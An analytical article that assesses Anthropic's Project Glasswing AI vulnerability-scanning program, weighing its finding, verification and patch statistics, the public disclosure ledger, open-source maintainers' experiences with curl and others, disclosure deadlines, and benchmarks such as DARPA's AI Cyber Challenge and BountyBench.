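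The 90.6% true positive rate covers only findings that the model rated high or critical. The rate could be quite different for the 16,817 candidates that it rated lower. On its dashboard, Anthropic now counts a finding as a true positive even if it is a duplicate or the maintainer decides not to fix it. If the May figure used the same definition, some of the 1,587 real findings could not have led to a new fix.

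Anthropic estimated that the scan had found nearly 3,900 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, or 62.4% of 6,202 findings. This assumes that the 4,450 unchecked findings are serious as often as the checked ones. If the reviewers began with the most convincing cases, a smaller share of the rest would be serious. If that share were half as large as among the checked findings, the total would be about 2,500.

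The 530 reported flaws include some that are not among the 1,094 confirmed ones, because some maintainers asked for findings before a human had checked them. Anthropic had sent 1,129 of these unchecked findings, including 175 that the model rated high or critical. Anthropic may therefore have reported up to a third of the 530 without a human check.

In May, Anthropic had still not reported another 827 confirmed serious flaws to maintainers, which was more than it had reported so far. It was short of people to check findings and write reports, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down.

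### Why so few patches had arrived

The 75 patches are 1.2% of the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. The Hacker News (2026) reports 97 patches across all severity levels. Anthropic offered three explanations for the low number: most reports were still within the 90-day disclosure period, some maintainers fix flaws without publishing a notice, and its reports were adding to the workload of people who were already overworked.

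Anthropic said that high- and critical-severity bugs took two weeks to patch on average, but this average covers only bugs that had already been patched, so it can understate the delay. If ten maintainers each fix a flaw in two weeks and 90 others never fix it, the average is still two weeks.

Anthropic's dashboard could undercount patched flaws because it may miss silent fixes, which Anthropic uses Claude to look for. It could also overcount them, because it includes any patch that lands after Anthropic sends a report, even if the maintainer was already planning the repair.

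The first explanation, that too little time had passed since the reports, has become weaker. The 90-day period for everything reported by May ended in August, but VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger in November. Some serious flaws had passed their deadline by then, and Anthropic was giving their maintainers another 30 days before publishing them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. A shortage of maintainers' time fits this pattern better.

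Meanwhile, the backlog grew, and by 8 October Anthropic had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate bugs, roughly a fifth, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who wanted everything in bulk, more than four times as many as in May.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the low number of patches "weird" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Protecting users justifies hiding where an unpatched flaw is and how it works, but not leaving out how Anthropic chose which 1,752 findings to check. Explaining that choice would help outsiders judge its estimate of 3,900 without revealing anything to attackers.

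### Reducing exposed code

In October, Anthropic also used Claude to examine 25 large open-source projects, totaling more than five million lines, for code that attackers can reach unnecessarily. This approach doesn't require finding each flaw. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes three kinds of problem: features that are on by default although users don't need them, settings that weaken security when combined, and complicated code that runs before a user logs in.

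One conflict between two settings had gone unnoticed for 21 years. The first setting required clients to prove their identity with a certificate. The programmers intended the second only to delay that check, but it switched the check off, and the software accepted both settings without a warning.

OpenSSH, which people use to log in to remote machines, processed data for an experimental signature method before checking whether the method was allowed. Anyone who connected could therefore reach the method's 4,500 lines of code, even though it was switched off by default. After Anthropic reported this, OpenSSH moved the check first in version 10.6. On a machine with the default settings, a stranger can no longer exploit any undiscovered flaw in that code.

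A change like OpenSSH's may be a better use of a maintainer's time than fixing one more bug, because it protects against every flaw in the code it closes off. But it would barely affect the usual counts, since nobody can count the unknown flaws it makes harmless. Those counts also include problems that are not vulnerabilities, such as some of the nearly 500 that Claude found.

### Mozilla, Cloudflare and other partners

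The partners in Project Glasswing searched mainly their own software, and some got much better results. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Fixed vulnerabilities are much stronger evidence than a count of candidates. The comparison between versions is less reliable because Mozilla may have searched more code, or used more time and computing, the second time.

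Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its team considers the false positive rate better than human testers'. Anthropic doesn't give that rate or say how many of the bugs Cloudflare has fixed.

In their first month, about 50 partners together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Palo Alto Networks put over five times the usual number of patches into one release, and Microsoft expected the number in its own releases to keep growing for some time. Patch counts are easier to check than claims about bugs a model found privately, because customers can see the patches.

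Anthropic says its work with an unreleased research model led to 62 CVEs for Google's Chrome browser, all of high or critical severity. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* points out that nobody has independently repeated the tests.

Anthropic chose which partners to mention in its update, and a partner that found little has no particular reason to publicise it. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that Anthropic's public ledger doesn't include flaws that companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find in their own software and quietly patch. These fixes may be the program's largest benefit, so outsiders can't check how large that benefit is.

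### The October survey

Anthropic's largest count comes from a survey of its partners, who reported finding at least 129,000 "verified" vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Anthropic found another 5,500 in open-source software between April and October. More than 33,000 of the combined total, about a quarter, were of high or critical severity. That share is similar to Cloudflare's 20% and the 27% in Anthropic's May scan.

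Punto Informatico (2026) reports that only 33 organisations supplied the data, so they found an average of about 3,900 vulnerabilities each. This is plausible for a company with hundreds of millions of lines of code. A few very large companies could also account for most of the total, in which case most of the organisations found fewer than the average.

It's unclear what "verified" means. For Anthropic's own 5,500 findings, it probably means that a person confirmed them. Anthropic had reviewed about 6,000 candidates by October, and 5,500 is 92% of that, close to its usual true positive rate. The partners presumably applied their own standards. Some may have counted only flaws that an engineer had reproduced, while others may have counted any that the model had reproduced in a test. Some may also have counted duplicates.

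The patch count is even harder to use, because fewer than half of the surveyed partners said how many issues they had patched, according to Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Punto Informatico reports more than 9,300 patches, which would be 7% of the 129,000 vulnerabilities, but the vulnerabilities come from 33 organisations and the patches from 16 at most.

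The fix rate among the partners that answered depends on how many of the 129,000 vulnerabilities they found. They patched about 14% of their findings if they found half of the total, and about 72% if they found a tenth. Both figures assume that each patch fixes one flaw and that none of the 9,300 patches are for Anthropic's own open-source findings. Anthropic could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing the vulnerability and patch counts for the partners that reported both.

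CNA reports that Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because the survey covered a limited number of partners. Five times 129,000 is 645,000. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published a calculation, but simple scaling gives a similar answer, since Glasswing had about 200 members, roughly six times the 33 surveyed.

That scaling is probably too generous, and the fivefold figure is best treated as a guess. About 150 of the members joined in June and had only two months to search before the survey period ended, while the first 50 had about four. If all 33 respondents came from the first group, adjusting for time reduces the multiplier from six to just under four. Organisations that had used the model heavily may also have been more likely to respond. The newer members included hospitals and water companies, which write much less software than Microsoft does.

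### Why companies fix their own code faster

Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's code-scanning product, used it with Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks, or about 100 a day. The open-source scan used a stronger model but had led to 97 patches after several months.

Anthropic says this is largely because companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. If the phone company that uses Quillpix finds a flaw in its own app, a manager can tell a paid programmer to fix it this week. The programmer knows the code, has tests for it and can ask a colleague about the strange parts. Nobody has to write a report to convince a stranger. If the flaw is on the company's own servers, the company can also install the patch the same day.

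If the flaw is in Quillpix, the phone company has to wait for two volunteers who may have 20 other reports to read and no manager to give them time for the work. The volunteers also have to be more careful about changing the code, because they can't see all the programs that depend on it.

A project's ability to fix the flaws AI finds depends more on paid staff and control of releases than on whether its code is open. Firefox is open-source, but Mozilla employs engineers, decides when to release a new version and can send it to users automatically. That is why Mozilla could fix 271 flaws in one version while many smaller projects struggled with a few reports.

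The comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The 2,100 patches came from an unknown number of customers, and Anthropic didn't report how severe the patched flaws were or how many others the customers left unfixed. Companies may have patched the easy ones first. Repairs can also be slow even with paid staff, since a bank may need months to test a change to its payment system.

Searching for bugs is getting cheaper. Claude Security now runs on Mythos 5.2, which starts at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is less than a third of Mythos Preview's price. A $10,000 credit that bought 80 million output tokens in April would now buy 250 million, but the two Quillpix volunteers have no more free time to handle bug reports than they did then.

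### Actual risk, missing comparisons and prevented attacks

Severity ratings describe how much damage a flaw could do, but the actual risk depends on where the software runs. The caption flaw is dangerous in a phone app that opens photos from strangers but hardly matters in a museum archive with no internet connection. Aviv Nahum, head of the security company Above Security, told Todd that attackers choose flaws for practical reasons, such as whether they can reach them and what they would gain. Diana Kelley, security chief at Noma Security, said "a large CVE count isn't proof of value", though she also thinks defenders shouldn't wait for an attack before fixing a flaw.

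Totals count every flaw equally, however serious it is and however many people use the software. The flaw in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use, could have let an attacker run a fake banking website that looked legitimate. Fixing it was probably worth more than fixing hundreds of crashes in programs that few people run.

The counts also don't show what defenders would have found without the programs. Most of Glasswing's partners already had security teams, fuzzers and scanners. Anthropic acknowledges that many publicly available models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. Schneier goes further and says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. If he is right, partners could have got many of the same results from a publicly available model.

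A company could test this by giving two similar teams the same code and the same number of working hours, with one team using the restricted model and the other using the best public tools. After a few months, it could count the serious flaws each team had fixed. Mozilla's comparison of Firefox 148 and 150 and Google's attempt to find the SQLite flaw by fuzzing were partial tests of this kind, but neither held everything else equal.

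Prevented attacks are the hardest to count, because counting one requires knowing that an attacker was going to use the flaw. Google claimed one such case in July 2025, saying that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, that only attackers knew about and that they were preparing to use. The evidence for their plans came from Google's own threat intelligence team, so outsiders can't check the claim independently.

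Anthropic's clearest example of a prevented crime is a payment fraud that involved no software flaw. An attacker took over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls to get a transfer approved. The bank, a Glasswing partner, used Mythos Preview to help detect the fraud and stopped a $1.5 million payment.

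## What public records and open-source maintainers show

Outsiders can't inspect what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products, but they can check some of Anthropic's work on open-source software. Anthropic publishes a ledger of its open-source findings, and several maintainers have described what it was like to receive them.

### How the ledger works

Anthropic has to keep unpatched flaws secret, which makes it hard to prove later what it knew and when. It therefore publishes a hash of each finding first and the details afterwards. For the caption flaw in Quillpix, Anthropic would write a record with the project's name, the code version, the flaw's location and description, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings so far. It would then hash the record with SHA-3-512, a standard function that turns any text into a string of 128 characters. Changing one letter of the record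 would produce a completely different string.

Anthropic says it adds detail to each ledger entry in stages. At first, the entry contains only the hash and a date. After sending the report, Anthropic adds the status, severity ratings and discovery date. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and the type of flaw, and normally publishes the record itself. Anyone can then hash the record and compare the result with the ledger.

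A match proves that Anthropic hasn't changed the record since the hash became public. If Claude rated the caption flaw critical and the volunteers thought it trivial, Anthropic couldn't lower Claude's rating without being detected. The hash is weaker evidence of timing, because Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day the hash became public. Anthropic has also updated the ledger in a few large batches, so a hash dated June might have appeared months later. A match also doesn't show that the flaw is real, since a false alarm can be hashed too.

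Anthropic marks some entries as "withdrawn" or "duplicate", and both labels are easy to misread. It withdraws entries for findings that were wrong or repeated a known issue, but also entries whose records it has edited, because an edited record has a new hash and needs a new entry. "Duplicate" means that another of Anthropic's own entries covers the same bug, not that somebody else found it first. Anthropic never removes a hash, so both kinds of entry stay visible.

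### VulnCheck's recounts

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, has followed the project since April. He keeps his own list of CVEs credited to Anthropic, compiled from the CVE catalogue, GitHub advisories, Linux kernel changes and Anthropic's ledger. He also reads advisories by hand to catch credits that a search would miss. VulnCheck sells information about which vulnerabilities attackers are using, so it gains if customers conclude that most newly found flaws can wait. But Garrity works from public sources, so others can repeat his counts.

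Anthropic launched its vulnerability disclosure ledger on 22 May. In June, Garrity complained in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that it hadn't changed in nearly three weeks. The ledger marked 27 findings as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 97. It also lacked CVE-2026-4747, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system and the only CVE Anthropic had mentioned when it announced Glasswing. Anthropic has since added it. Anthropic also hadn't disclosed ten findings that were past their 90-day deadline.

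By September, the ledger had severity ratings from both Claude and the maintainers for some findings. Claude had rated 91.5% of these findings as high or critical, but the maintainers had rated only 51.3% that way (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*). So maintainers agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high or critical ratings, a little less than the 62.4% that outside firms had confirmed in May. The true agreement may be even lower, because maintainers usually publish a rating as part of an advisory, and flaws they thought too minor for an advisory are mostly missing from the comparison.

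The table combines Garrity's counts of the ledger with the totals on Anthropic's own dashboard.

| | Late May to June | September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Entries with a public status | – | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked fixed in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Withdrawn | – | 245 | 419 |
| Duplicates | – | 2 | 1,654 |

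VulnCheck's November post gives 1,654 duplicates in the text and 1,670 in a table. The lower number is probably right, because only it adds up with the other categories to 7,349.

The 217 findings marked fixed are 0.57% of all 37,966 candidates and 4.1% of the 5,276 ledger entries that are neither duplicates nor withdrawn. Infosecurity Magazine put the share of all candidates at less than 0.5%. Anthropic had reported 96% of the 5,276 to maintainers, counting the fixed ones. The magazine gave that figure as almost 13%, which, according to the ledger, is the share of all candidates that maintainers had received but not yet fixed. Anthropic sent out many of the 5,276 without an independent check, although the magazine called them "validated".

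Garrity argues that the rising number of duplicates casts doubt on Anthropic's true positive rate, which went up from 91.4% to 94.2% between September and November. But Anthropic counts a real bug as a true positive even if it is a duplicate, so the two figures are compatible. He also presents the duplicates as proof of his earlier warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic was holding them, but Anthropic defines duplicates as repeats of its own findings. Better evidence is that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws revealed by September before Anthropic reported them. In one case, the security company AISLE had found a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report.

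The duplicates may still have taken up maintainers' time. Anthropic's count of the unreviewed reports it had sent them fell from nearly 5,000 in early October to 3,225 on 2 November, after it stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. That suggests it had sent well over a thousand reports that it later withdrew or that described a flaw already covered by another report, and someone had to read them to find that out.

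### 217, 629 and 9,300 fixes

Garrity wrote that Anthropic had "fixed just 15 more" findings between September and November, but maintainers do most of the fixing, and 15 is almost certainly too low. The dashboard's count of patched findings rose by 208 over roughly the same period, from 421 to 629.

Anthropic doesn't explain why its ledger and dashboard show different numbers of fixes. Their totals for findings received by maintainers nearly match, with 5,083 in the ledger, counting both fixed and waiting findings, and 5,087 on the dashboard. One likely reason for the gap in fixes is that Anthropic may not mark a finding as fixed in the ledger until its 45-day wait after a patch is over. Garrity suspects carelessness, and another mismatch gives that view some support. In September, Anthropic's separate list of CVEs contained 70, while its main ledger contained 82.

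The dashboard's count of 629 is probably the better estimate. It means that maintainers had patched 12.4% of the findings they had received, up from 6.1% in May, while the number of reports more than tripled. They patched more than 500 additional flaws in just over five months, but about seven in eight reported findings still had no known patch.

Even 629 may be too low, because Anthropic can miss silent fixes. If the Quillpix volunteers rewrote the whole caption reader during other work, they would remove the flaw without mentioning it in the release notes.

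Anthropic's ledger is evidence about what happens when the company searches other people's code. The more than 9,300 patches in its October survey were mostly for flaws that the responding companies found in their own products, which the ledger leaves out. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that only 217 of the 9,300 patches were real, or that Glasswing as a whole fixed only 0.57% of what it found.

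These counts also leave out work like the OpenSSH change described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026). The maintainers used patches from Anthropic to move a security check in version 10.5. Claude then found two ways around the check, one of which let a client misreport the type of key it was sending. Anthropic and the maintainers closed both gaps in version 10.6. Together, the changes cut the code reachable before login by about a fifth.

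### How long the backlog would take to clear

In June, Garrity estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to send maintainers all 23,019 of its findings. He based this on the 1,596 it had already sent in what he took to be about 60 days, or roughly 27 a day. The total includes those 1,596, so sending the rest at that pace would have taken about 2.2 years.

Garrity conceded that many candidates would be false alarms and never need a report. But Anthropic had reached 27 a day only by skipping outside checks on most of the findings. Outside firms had checked 467 of the 1,596.

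The same calculation gives a worse result for November. Between 22 May and 2 November, Anthropic's count of reported findings grew by about 21 a day, while its count of candidates grew by about 91 a day. Nearly 33,000 candidates remained unreported. At 21 a day, Anthropic would need more than four years to report them, even if Claude found nothing new. Anthropic's removal of duplicates makes the reporting pace look slower than it was, but the backlog would have grown even without that correction.

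Reports can also be delayed after findings are checked. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 reports through that process. Duplicates and already known flaws explain part of the gap, and Anthropic may have sent some of the other findings directly. It also says it is still holding many confirmed bugs because it lacks the capacity to report them.

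I would treat all these durations as signs of direction, not as forecasts. Anthropic could clear most of the backlog tomorrow by discarding the least serious candidates, with little effect on anyone's safety. The number of serious, confirmed flaws waiting and how long they have waited matter more, but the headline totals don't show either.

### Only two known to be exploited

Attackers are known to have used two of the 442 CVEs that Garrity traced to Anthropic by November. One is CVE-2026-26980, a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let a stranger read a website's database. Garrity takes the low number as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger when it launched Glasswing.

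Many of these flaws may be too hard to reach, or too little use to an attacker, to be worth exploiting. But a successful defensive program would also result in few exploited flaws, because people would find and patch them before attackers did. If Quillpix fixes its caption flaw and the hospital installs the patch, nobody will attack the hospital that way, and the flaw will join the 440.

VulnCheck can also list only attacks that somebody noticed, and some of the CVEs are so recent that attackers have had little time to use them. A fairer test would compare how often attackers used these flaws with how often they used flaws of similar severity that other researchers found in similar software during the same months. It would also help to know whether the attacks on Ghost began before or after the patch. Attacks before the patch would mean that Anthropic's warning came too late, while attacks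 after it might mean that attackers learned what to do from the published fix.

Garrity also points out that 442 is only about 0.5% of the 93,450 CVEs published so far in 2026. That comparison seems weak to me because it sets one program against every other researcher and company in the world, and it ignores severity. His figure does show that most of this year's CVEs have nothing to do with Anthropic's program.

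### Forty-five reports for curl

Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and its library, libcurl, is built into a huge number of other products. Its code is among the most thoroughly tested of its kind, so the remaining bugs are hard to find. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, has written the most detailed account of what it is like to receive bug reports produced with AI.

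In May, curl's maintainers received their first Mythos analysis, which covered 178,000 lines of code, Stenberg wrote on his blog (daniel.haxx.se, 2026). Of the five reported findings, one was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms, according to Garrity.

The next important report came on 15 September and was much better. Luna Tong of Anthropic had found a flaw with OSS Scanner, which the company had not yet opened to the public. If someone used curl to upload a file to a malicious server, the server could in principle run its own code on that person's machine. Curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg praised the report and called the flaw one of the worst in curl in a long time, though he thought a successful attack unlikely because the attacker would need to know a lot about the victim's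 system. He rated its severity high, a rating curl had given only two other flaws since 2021.

A curl maintainer enrolled the project in OSS Scanner at the end of October. On 5 November the team received an automated email announcing 45 vulnerabilities, one of which Claude rated medium and 44 low. It came with another 23 findings that Claude classed as ordinary bugs. Stenberg posted the 45 reports publicly over several days to spread out the work. An early count, which VulnCheck and Infosecurity Magazine both repeated, covered 34 of them: the team had rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. The final verdicts come from Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*:

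| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Real bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The report in the last row recommended replacing correct code in curl with a version that would have created the vulnerability the report warned about. A tired volunteer who trusted the report could have made the change.

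These results help explain how Anthropic can claim a true positive rate above 90% while maintainers complain. Claude found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases (91%), but only 11% of the reports matched their subject lines. Outside firms decide whether a finding is real, whereas maintainers also ask whether it could harm anyone using the software normally. Stenberg says that AI models often construct strange combinations of options that no real program would use. He concludes that the reports were of high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too often.

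The 11% shouldn't be applied to other projects. Curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, and years of testing had already removed many of its easier flaws. The batch also contained nothing that Claude had rated as serious. Still, 80% of Anthropic's reports turned out to be "just a bug" rather than a vulnerability, compared with about 43% of the ordinary vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026.

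Checking 45 reports would take 135 hours at the three hours per candidate guessed earlier for Quillpix. Some of Anthropic's proposed patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a very long report and write the fix. After 13 days, 11 of the bugs still needed attention. Stenberg says it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

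The September flaw and the November batch came from the same scanner. An Anthropic employee reported one serious flaw in September, with a working demonstration. The November batch came from an automated system that sent all its findings, and curl's maintainers had to work out which ones mattered.

### Maintainers under strain

Anthropic is only one source of curl's vulnerability reports. In posts collected in daniel.haxx.se's *Tag Archives*, Stenberg describes hundreds of them arriving over a few months, all involving AI. He says invented reports, a serious nuisance in 2025, had almost disappeared by spring 2026. The maintainers now face "high volume, high quality" reports, which are harder to deal with because they can't throw them away.

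One way curl tried to cope was to accept no vulnerability reports in July. Stenberg says the team felt relieved within days and went back to improving the program. He had promised to keep supporting paying customers during the break, which might have encouraged worried companies to buy support contracts, but none did. Companies that depend on curl apparently either didn't notice the pause or didn't think it was worth paying to avoid, which is a clear example of the free-rider problem.

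Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public, where anyone can help to assess and fix them. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to use a flaw before the fix is released, so he limits the practice to flaws that aren't terrible. The volume of reports has thus led a very careful project to give up secrecy for most of its vulnerabilities. Stenberg doesn't blame Anthropic for this, and says that if the company hadn't reported its 45 findings, somebody else with a capable model might well have.

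FFmpeg's volunteers had a similar dispute with Google in late 2025, after Google's Big Sleep reported a flaw in FFmpeg's code for a little-used video format from a 1990s computer game. The volunteers objected that a company as rich as Google should send a patch or money with its reports instead of leaving unpaid people to meet its deadline. The usual reply is that attackers can exploit obscure formats too, because a program may open a malicious file even if its user has never heard of the format. This is a good reason to fix the flaw or disable the old code, but it doesn't settle who should do the work.

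### Maintainers who welcome the reports

Other maintainers are more positive. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation called the AI reports of early 2025 "appalling", but said that Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those written by people and sometimes better. He said an engineer can immediately verify a report that includes a working exploit. His comments were favorable publicity for Anthropic as it launched OSS Scanner.

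Linux kernel developers have also patched flaws that Anthropic reported. In one case, Mythos Preview combined several of these flaws to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary user account. Anthropic supports its claim that maintainers now receive good reports by linking to a message on a kernel mailing list. One message chosen by the company is weak evidence of what kernel developers think in general, but the patches are public.

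Arapov and Stenberg both say that the reports are mostly accurate and the reproduction steps are useful, so they disagree less than it may seem. Arapov focuses on whether a report makes an engineer's job easier, while Stenberg worries mainly about the number of reports and how little most of them matter. Staffing may explain part of the difference, since a salaried engineer can treat a true but minor report as an easy improvement, while a volunteer has to give up an evening for it.

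### OSS Scanner moves the checking to maintainers

OSS Scanner skips the human review that had been Anthropic's bottleneck. It sends Claude's reports straight to the maintainers, and Anthropic warned that some might be incorrect or invalid, according to Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*.

To join, maintainers submit a file describing the project and an isolated test environment with no internet connection. They can tell the scanner which inputs to treat as hostile, how to rate severity and what patches they want. This could correct some of the mistakes in curl's reports, for example if maintainers specify that an absurd combination of options doesn't count. Later scans look for new flaws and for old ones that Claude missed. Maintainers had submitted 116 requests to join by the time of the announcement, according to Infobae's *Anthropic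 ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026).

Before the launch, penetration testers checked 97 findings from an early version of the scanner across 48 projects. They judged that 85 were suitable for coordinated disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid. That is far better than curl's result, but the test included only findings rated high or critical, and the projects' maintainers didn't judge them. A maintainer deciding whether to join would probably want to know how often low-rated findings are valid, since they made up almost all of curl's batch.

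Joining Anthropic's OSS Scanner service is voluntary, which answers part of the objection that Anthropic is pushing its work onto volunteers. Projects can pause the reports or leave, and those that never join still get human-reviewed reports through the normal process. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page says the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

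This condition excludes the projects that most need help. The two Quillpix volunteers can't keep up with the reports they have, so by Anthropic's advice they should stay out and wait for a human-reviewed report. That process is slower and has a backlog of tens of thousands of candidates. They would be better off if somebody paid a reviewer to check the scanner's findings before passing them on, as Akrites' response team is meant to do for some packages.

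OSS Scanner mostly makes an existing practice easier. By 2 November, Anthropic had already sent 63% of its reported findings directly to maintainers, without a check by an outside firm. Skipping the check saves the company money, but the check was one of the few parts of its program that paid for human time instead of computing.

### Thirty days to fix a serious flaw

Starting in January 2027, Anthropic will shorten its deadline for serious flaws from 90 days to 30. The company cites the growing risk of rediscovery, and also argues that the old deadlines assumed people would write the fixes, whereas models can now help. If a maintainer doesn't answer, Anthropic will aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

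Curl's experience in September shows how tight a 30-day deadline is. Anthropic reported the high-severity flaw on 15 September. The team confirmed it within hours and released the fixed version on 14 October, 29 days after the report. The team was experienced, treated the flaw as urgent and rushed the release. Curl normally releases every eight weeks, which is longer than the 45 days Anthropic will allow for less serious flaws. A project that took a week to read the report, or whose only expert was on holiday, would miss the 30-day deadline.

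Anthropic's argument that fixes no longer happen at human speed is also only partly true of curl. Its maintainers dealt with about 30 bugs in just 13 days, but Stenberg says most of the fixes took human effort.

A short deadline still has advantages for users. Stenberg's team worked faster because the flaw was serious, and a firm date may make other projects work faster too. If attackers are likely to find the flaw anyway, an early warning at least lets the hospital switch captions off. The policy is hardest to defend when maintainers are willing to fix the flaw but overloaded, and users have no workaround.

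Anthropic acknowledges that the change puts more pressure on maintainers. Its earlier commitments on draft patches and the pace of large batches still apply. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic will negotiate longer periods for critical infrastructure, other software that is hard to update, and flaws that require a change to a shared internet standard. Eligible maintainers can also get six free months of Claude Ultra, a paid plan.

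None of these exceptions is specifically for a project with too few people, although some serious reports had already passed even the 90-day limit. If the Quillpix volunteers couldn't fix a flaw in 90 days, a free subscription is unlikely to let them fix it in 30, but paying someone to help them might.

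## Controlled tests of attack and defense with the same models

Controlled tests can show how many flaws a model misses and whether it helps an attacker more than a maintainer. The developers' totals and the public records don't show either. The tests can do this because researchers know the flaws in advance. They can also give the same model the same code, time and budget, and score finding, exploiting and patching separately.

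With Quillpix, a researcher could ask one copy of a model to search the code, a second to write an exploit after being told about the caption flaw, and a third to write a patch. Suppose the researcher repeats this with 100 flaws, and the model writes working exploits for 80 but correct patches for only 50. The model can then exploit at least 30 flaws that it can't patch, and a person has to fix those.

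### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the largest test of automated defence, the AI Cyber Challenge, from 2023 to 2025. Forty-two teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help, and seven teams reached the final in August 2025. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, including curl, and gave the systems about 143 hours. A patch earned up to six points, and an input that triggered a flaw earned up to two. The results can be used to compare finding flaws with patching them, but not attack with defence, because the systems did not have to build full exploits.

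Together the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37%. The seven systems also found real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. DARPA counted 18, with 11 patches. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) counted 25, with 12 patched, in *SoK*, an analysis of the competition's records.

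DARPA's average cost of $152 per task isn't the price of a repair, because a task could be as small as judging whether a security alert was valid. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. The total comes to about $8,300 for each planted flaw the teams patched. A single system would have cost less, since seven teams were often solving the same problem.

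Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for the final, or $50,000 per team. Teams spent $82,000 on models, about 8% of the combined $1.05 million, though they also needed credits to develop and rehearse. No team used up its budget in the final, so running out of credits didn't hold these teams back.

Engineering problems held the teams back more. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored nearly 80% more points than the runner-up, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gaps between teams to whether their systems kept running. One program took up about a terabyte of disk space when built, which probably crashed the systems of two of the strongest rivals. The final scores are therefore a poor guide to which team's AI was best at security.

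In the same analysis, the researchers also ran ordinary fuzzing, without a language model, on the planted flaws, a comparison mostly missing from the developers' own counts. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Six of the seven competing systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, probably because of their language models. For example, a model could read the code, work out what format a file needed, and write a file that reached the flaw.

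The 86% doesn't measure the share of unknown flaws such a system would find in ordinary software. Experts designed most of the planted flaws to resemble old ones, and made some easy to find so they could test patching.

### Scoring both sides on the same flaws

*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared attack and defence more directly. It used 40 flaws from 25 real systems, and each flaw had earned its finder a reward of between $10 and $30,485. Eight AI agents (models with tools that let them act on a computer) had up to three attempts at each of three tasks: detecting a flaw with no hints, exploiting a described flaw, and patching a described flaw.

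Detection was the hardest task. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex with the o3 model, detected 12.5% of the flaws, worth $3,720 in rewards, at a computing cost of about $123. It exploited 47.5% and patched 90%. The patches were worth $14,152 and cost $45 to produce. The researchers put no value on the exploits because the damage from an attack is harder to estimate, so the dollar figures can't be used to compare the gains of attackers and defenders. Their totals of $9,700 for detection and $69,508 for patching combine the results of all eight agents, so they count the same reward several times.

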